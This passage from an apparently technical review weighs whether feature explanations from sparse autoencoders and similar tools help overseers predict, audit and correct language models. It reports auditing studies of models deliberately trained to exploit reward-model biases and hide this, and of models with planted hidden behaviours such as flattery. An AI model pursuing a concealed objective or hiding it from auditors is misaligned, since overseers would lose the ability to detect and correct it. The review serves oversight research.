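- one with the same treatment except for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output,
- the model as it was before training began,
- and, as a control, the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token it reads, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

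They trained new SAEs on each version and drew 100 features from every SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. Detection results were similar. The randomised versions did relatively badly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This trend is consistent with an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, in which scores did separate a trained model from a random one. It is also a problem for oversight, because the models people most need to oversee are much larger than any of these.

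Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs properly on these random models, so each SAE could learn whatever structure the model's activations contained. Paulo and colleagues instead used a baseline SAE whose own weights were random. Its features were arbitrary directions, which are hard to explain, and they got a median fuzzing score of only 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE.

A random network still passes on information about its input, so there is plenty of structure to find. Suppose the vector **x** for a token is a mixture of a few active concepts **z**, so that **x** = *D***z** plus noise. A layer that multiplies **x** by a random matrix *W* produces *WD***z** plus noise, which is still a mixture of the same few concepts in different directions. Heap and colleagues show that real layers, which are more complicated than one multiplication, may make such structure more pronounced. They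 leave open which of these mechanisms explains their results.

Many features of the randomised models detect a single word. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". An explanation that mentions the word will be true and will let a scorer predict the feature well. But the model can't write a sentence, so no feature in it contributes to any skill an overseer might want to understand.

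The explainer also sometimes attributed more meaning to a feature than it had. In a randomised model, one feature's top examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To measure how much a feature depends on a single word, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

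$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

Here *q* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in the randomised models. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations.

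So trained models do contain something that random ones lack, but the average score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. Their result concerns averages over samples of 100, on one family of models, and a high score on a feature with high entropy might still be good evidence of something learned. They recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the model. If the copy's features score just as well, the scores give no reason to believe that the explanations describe anything the model learned to do.

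## Whether explanations help people predict and check a model

The fifth premise is that an overseer does better with an explanation than without one. Overseers need to predict what the model will do, and they may not be able to even if they can predict when a feature fires.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a feature explained as "the customer reports a damaged item". An overseer reads 100 new messages that all report damage and correctly predicts that the feature will fire on every one. The chatbot grants a refund in 55 of these cases, because its decision also depends on the price, the date of purchase and what the customer has already been offered. An overseer who predicts a refund whenever the feature fires will be right 55 times, hardly better than tossing a coin. The explanation is accurate, and the feature may push the chatbot towards a refund, but knowing this barely helps the overseer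 predict whether the chatbot will grant one.

Overseers have to predict what a model will do on new inputs, find flaws nobody has told them about, and choose what to correct. Researchers have tested explanations on all of these tasks, sometimes with people as the readers and sometimes with models. Much of the evidence concerns explanations other than feature explanations, especially a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Those studies show whether readers can use a description of a model to predict its behavior better, but not how well feature explanations would work.

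### Predicting a model's answers

If readers are asked to predict a model's answer from its explanation, the explanation may give the answer away. For example, a model asked whether a pear would sink in water might explain that pears are less dense than water and therefore float, which tells readers that it answered no. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, credit Hase and colleagues (2020) with pointing out this problem, called leakage. They avoid it by asking readers to predict the model's answers to questions other than the one it explained, an approach called counterfactual simulatability.

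In one example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

For general-knowledge questions like this one, the readers were crowd workers who had passed a qualification exam. They read an explanation by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and predicted the model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, or said that the explanation didn't settle the matter. The measure is precision:

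$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

Readers could infer the model's answer from its explanation for about 59% of the follow-up questions. On those questions, the inferred answer matched the model's actual answer 80% of the time on average, a measure called precision.

We can't tell from the 80% how much the explanations added, because there was no comparison group that saw no explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01 to 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, even though the raters agreed moderately well (0.38). So an overseer who trusts the most plausible explanations won't be choosing the ones that predict best.

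*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) included the missing control. Its main reader, GPT-4, predicted how likely two small language models were to answer yes to questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as power-seeking and hiring. The questions had no objectively correct answer, so knowing the subject helped little. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with an explanation of each. It never saw an explanation for the question it had to predict, which rules out leakage. The explanations were the model's own reasons, contrasting examples, or lists of the most influential words from two different methods.

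On average, no kind of explanation reliably improved predictions over the answers alone. For one of the models, the error (a divergence that is 0 for a perfect prediction) was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use an explanation if it was good enough. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and roughly described how the formula worked, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Ten people also did part of the test, and no method clearly helped them overall. Some explanations helped them with the hiring questions, but none helped GPT-4 there.

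### More confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how accurately people predict a model's answers with and without its explanations, and how confident they are in their predictions. The 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

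With 700 predictions in each phase, a gain of two points is 14 predictions, which could be chance. Confidence rose much more. Some of that rise may come from seeing the questions a second time, but overseers who feel that much surer are likely to check less, even though they are wrong about as often as before. A persuasive detail sometimes led people to give up a correct prediction. These volunteers read a model's explanations of its own answers, so the effect could differ in size for feature explanations.

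Hong and Roth had two language models read explanations from three models and do the same task. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger reader and 31 for the weaker one, far more than it did for people. Part of this gain probably comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess and an explanation makes them less likely to do so. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

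Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found better agreement between GPT-4 and people, about as good as the agreement between one person and another. Their readers had strict instructions to infer only what followed from the explanation, which leaves less room for people and models to differ. When readers can use any strategy, a model's gain from explanations is weak evidence that people would gain too.

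### What an explanation adds about one particular model

Studies from 2026 with model readers found clearer benefits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on descriptions of people, such as heart patients and employees, and on moral dilemmas. Each model gave an answer, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two details. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

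$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 0.3. The 18 models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37. But for 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. But it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

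Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements kept 88% to 95% of the benefit. The researchers emphasize the remaining 5% to 12%, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain information about it that another model's explanations lack. The larger share matters more to an overseer, because it means that most of the benefit came from hearing sensible reasons for the answer, regardless of which model gave them.

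*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same two researchers, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage. The share of exact matches rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it saw a model's step-by-step reasoning about the first question, and by 10 to 17 points when it saw the sentence that had most influenced the first answer. When another model turned the same kind of evidence into more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points, so better writing didn't make up for less direct evidence. Reasoning by the model Llama improved predictions about Llama by 24 points and predictions about the other two models by 18 on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

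In ordinary cases, an overseer may do nearly as well by asking any capable model what it would answer and why. Explanations drawn from a model's internals should be most useful when the model does something a sensible outsider wouldn't expect.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses by language models, mostly to real users' prompts. They had an agent (a model that uses tools and decides its own next steps) edit the prompts to find out what caused the responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short random-number function, saying that `randomNum(10, 2)` gives values from 2 to 9 when the real range is 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

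The reader in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8. It saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use a tool up to five times. The tool was an SAE with automatically written feature descriptions, an NLA, or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. The SAE returned the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per call, so Opus could see up to 2,400 descriptions before answering.

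None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two subject models. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers, and after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings overnight. The tools did influence Opus, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled it or left out what mattered.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour itself. But among edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions identified the detail as its cause only 0.6% of the time. In a case like Gemma's, a reader could learn that the model was representing parameter names and a range of numbers without learning that the names caused the mistake.

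This directly tests the fifth premise for feature explanations, and the premise failed, though the reader was a model. A person might notice something that Opus missed, but would have to read a great many descriptions to answer a single question. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, an overseer with access to the model could more simply run the edited prompt and see what happens.

### Finding a hidden flaw

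In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that someone deliberately put into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using SAE features, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

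People succeeded in the game with feature explanations among their tools, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the game doesn't show that the explanations made the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this task depended on access to that data, and they raise the possibility that SAEs are mainly a complicated way of searching it.

To separate the two, they repeated the audit with an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Typically, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs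 did not reliably help, because they had features for individual biases but none for the idea of a reward-model bias.

The same agent did better with the NLA than without it, which is good evidence that the explanations helped, at least when a model reads them. But the NLA read a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Reward models didn't come up in the explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

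*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) ran a broader test on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool before listing ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. That tool did not use the target's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

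Some tools produced output that pointed to the hidden behaviour but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agents used the tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. An explanation can therefore be informative and still not satisfy the fifth premise. People who have to find one telling description among hundreds could easily have the same trouble.

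NLAs helped in an audit but not with Karvonen and colleagues' predictions, probably because the two tasks require different information. The planted objective was a distinctive idea that the model had learned from its training documents, so an explanation that named it provided most of the information needed for the audit. In Gemma's coding error, the relevant concepts were already visible in the prompt, so a useful explanation had to identify which of them caused the mistake. Naturally occurring flaws could be of either kind.

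An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, a flaw that nobody had planted. In NLA explanations, Anthropic's researchers saw that the model seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker very early on. They looked for training data that could have caused this and found translated English prompts paired with answers still in the original language. The researchers had therefore acted on the explanations and confirmed the result independently. No second team worked on the problem without an NLA, so it is unclear how much time the explanations saved.

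In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of explanations in a controlled experiment with people, though the explanations were charts of numbers and the models were much simpler. They randomly assigned 80 crowd workers to four groups and asked them whether a model's training data contained a certain error, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages. Workers who saw only the model's predictions were right 41% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also saw importance scores from a method called SHAP. Workers who saw scores from another method, LIME, were right 48% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than with no scores. So explanations can help people find a flaw, but the benefit depends on whether the explanation contains the right information for that flaw.

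### Choosing what to correct

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the strongest evidence that people can use features to decide what to remove from a model. A classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had come to rely on gender, because its training data linked gender with profession. The researchers identified the SAE features that affected the classifier's decisions, inspected each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. Removing all 55 almost completely ended the classifier's dependence on gender.

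For comparison, the researchers removed the 55 features with the largest effect on predicting gender, as measured on data in which gender and profession were balanced. This worked no better than removing the features they had picked by hand. In this test, human judgment substituted for balanced data, which an overseer often won't have. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used the same biographies with a different way of finding candidate features, again picked out the gender-related ones by hand, and got comparable results.

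These experiments show that the choice of features caused the improvement, but not that the written explanations did. Interpretability researchers inspected the features and chose among them, while an overseer who sees only a one-line explanation and its score has less information. The researchers also had a short list, because a causal analysis had already ruled out features with little effect on the classifier. They knew what to look for, since gender is easy to recognise and clearly shouldn't affect the classifier's prediction of someone's profession. An overseer who didn't already suspect the flaw would have a harder time choosing features.

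A language model can also select the features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) adapted the biography task to compare SAEs, using a language model to filter the 50 features that most affected the unwanted attribute. Scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made only a moderate difference to the comparison. Those 50 features had already been chosen using information about which attribute was unwanted, so the model had much less left to decide than the people in the original experiment.

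### When models read first and people read last

Nobody can read a description of every active feature, so an overseer will usually read a report by an agent that has read the descriptions. This makes it less clear that feature explanations have to mean anything to people.

If only an agent reads the explanations, it may be enough that a model can use them, which is roughly what a simulation score measures. The overseer still needs a conclusion they can check. For example, anyone can test the claim that the parameter names cause Gemma's mistake by renaming the parameters and counting the errors, without trusting any feature description. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation, including such experiments, at $1 to $2. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) expects that a model would find it hard to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with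 a range of tools, but adds that activation oracles have not yet clearly helped agents.

Testing explanations on models can also help researchers choose which ones to show people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained small models on the same tasks they gave to crowd workers, and the explanations that helped the models most were also the ones that helped people.

The same experiments show that people may not get as much out of an explanation as a model does. The task was to say how a prediction would change if one input increased. With LIME scores, the trained model was right 99.7% of the time and people were right 69.4%. People had all the information they needed to answer, but many couldn't extract it.

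An agent's report is also an explanation, so we again have to ask whether people understand it correctly and benefit from it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate when they read fluent prose by a language model, which is what an overseer would get from an agent. The agent may also be wrong. Even with the best tool in *AuditBench*, none of the agent's ten guesses was right in 42% of runs, and an overseer who sees only the conclusions can't tell which runs those were.

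How much this matters depends on what the report claims. An overseer can test a claim about behaviour without understanding the explanations that led to it. A claim that the chatbot knew its answer was false is harder to test from its behaviour alone. The overseer would have to go back to the evidence, which might be a few dozen feature explanations, and understand them as the agent did.

Neither auditing benchmark measured how well people can check the agents' conclusions, because models graded them. (Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 22 reports by hand, but only to adjust the model grader.) An experiment could measure this by giving overseers agents' reports, some with planted errors, and showing half of the overseers the underlying explanations. If that half caught more errors without rejecting more correct reports, the explanations would have improved their oversight.
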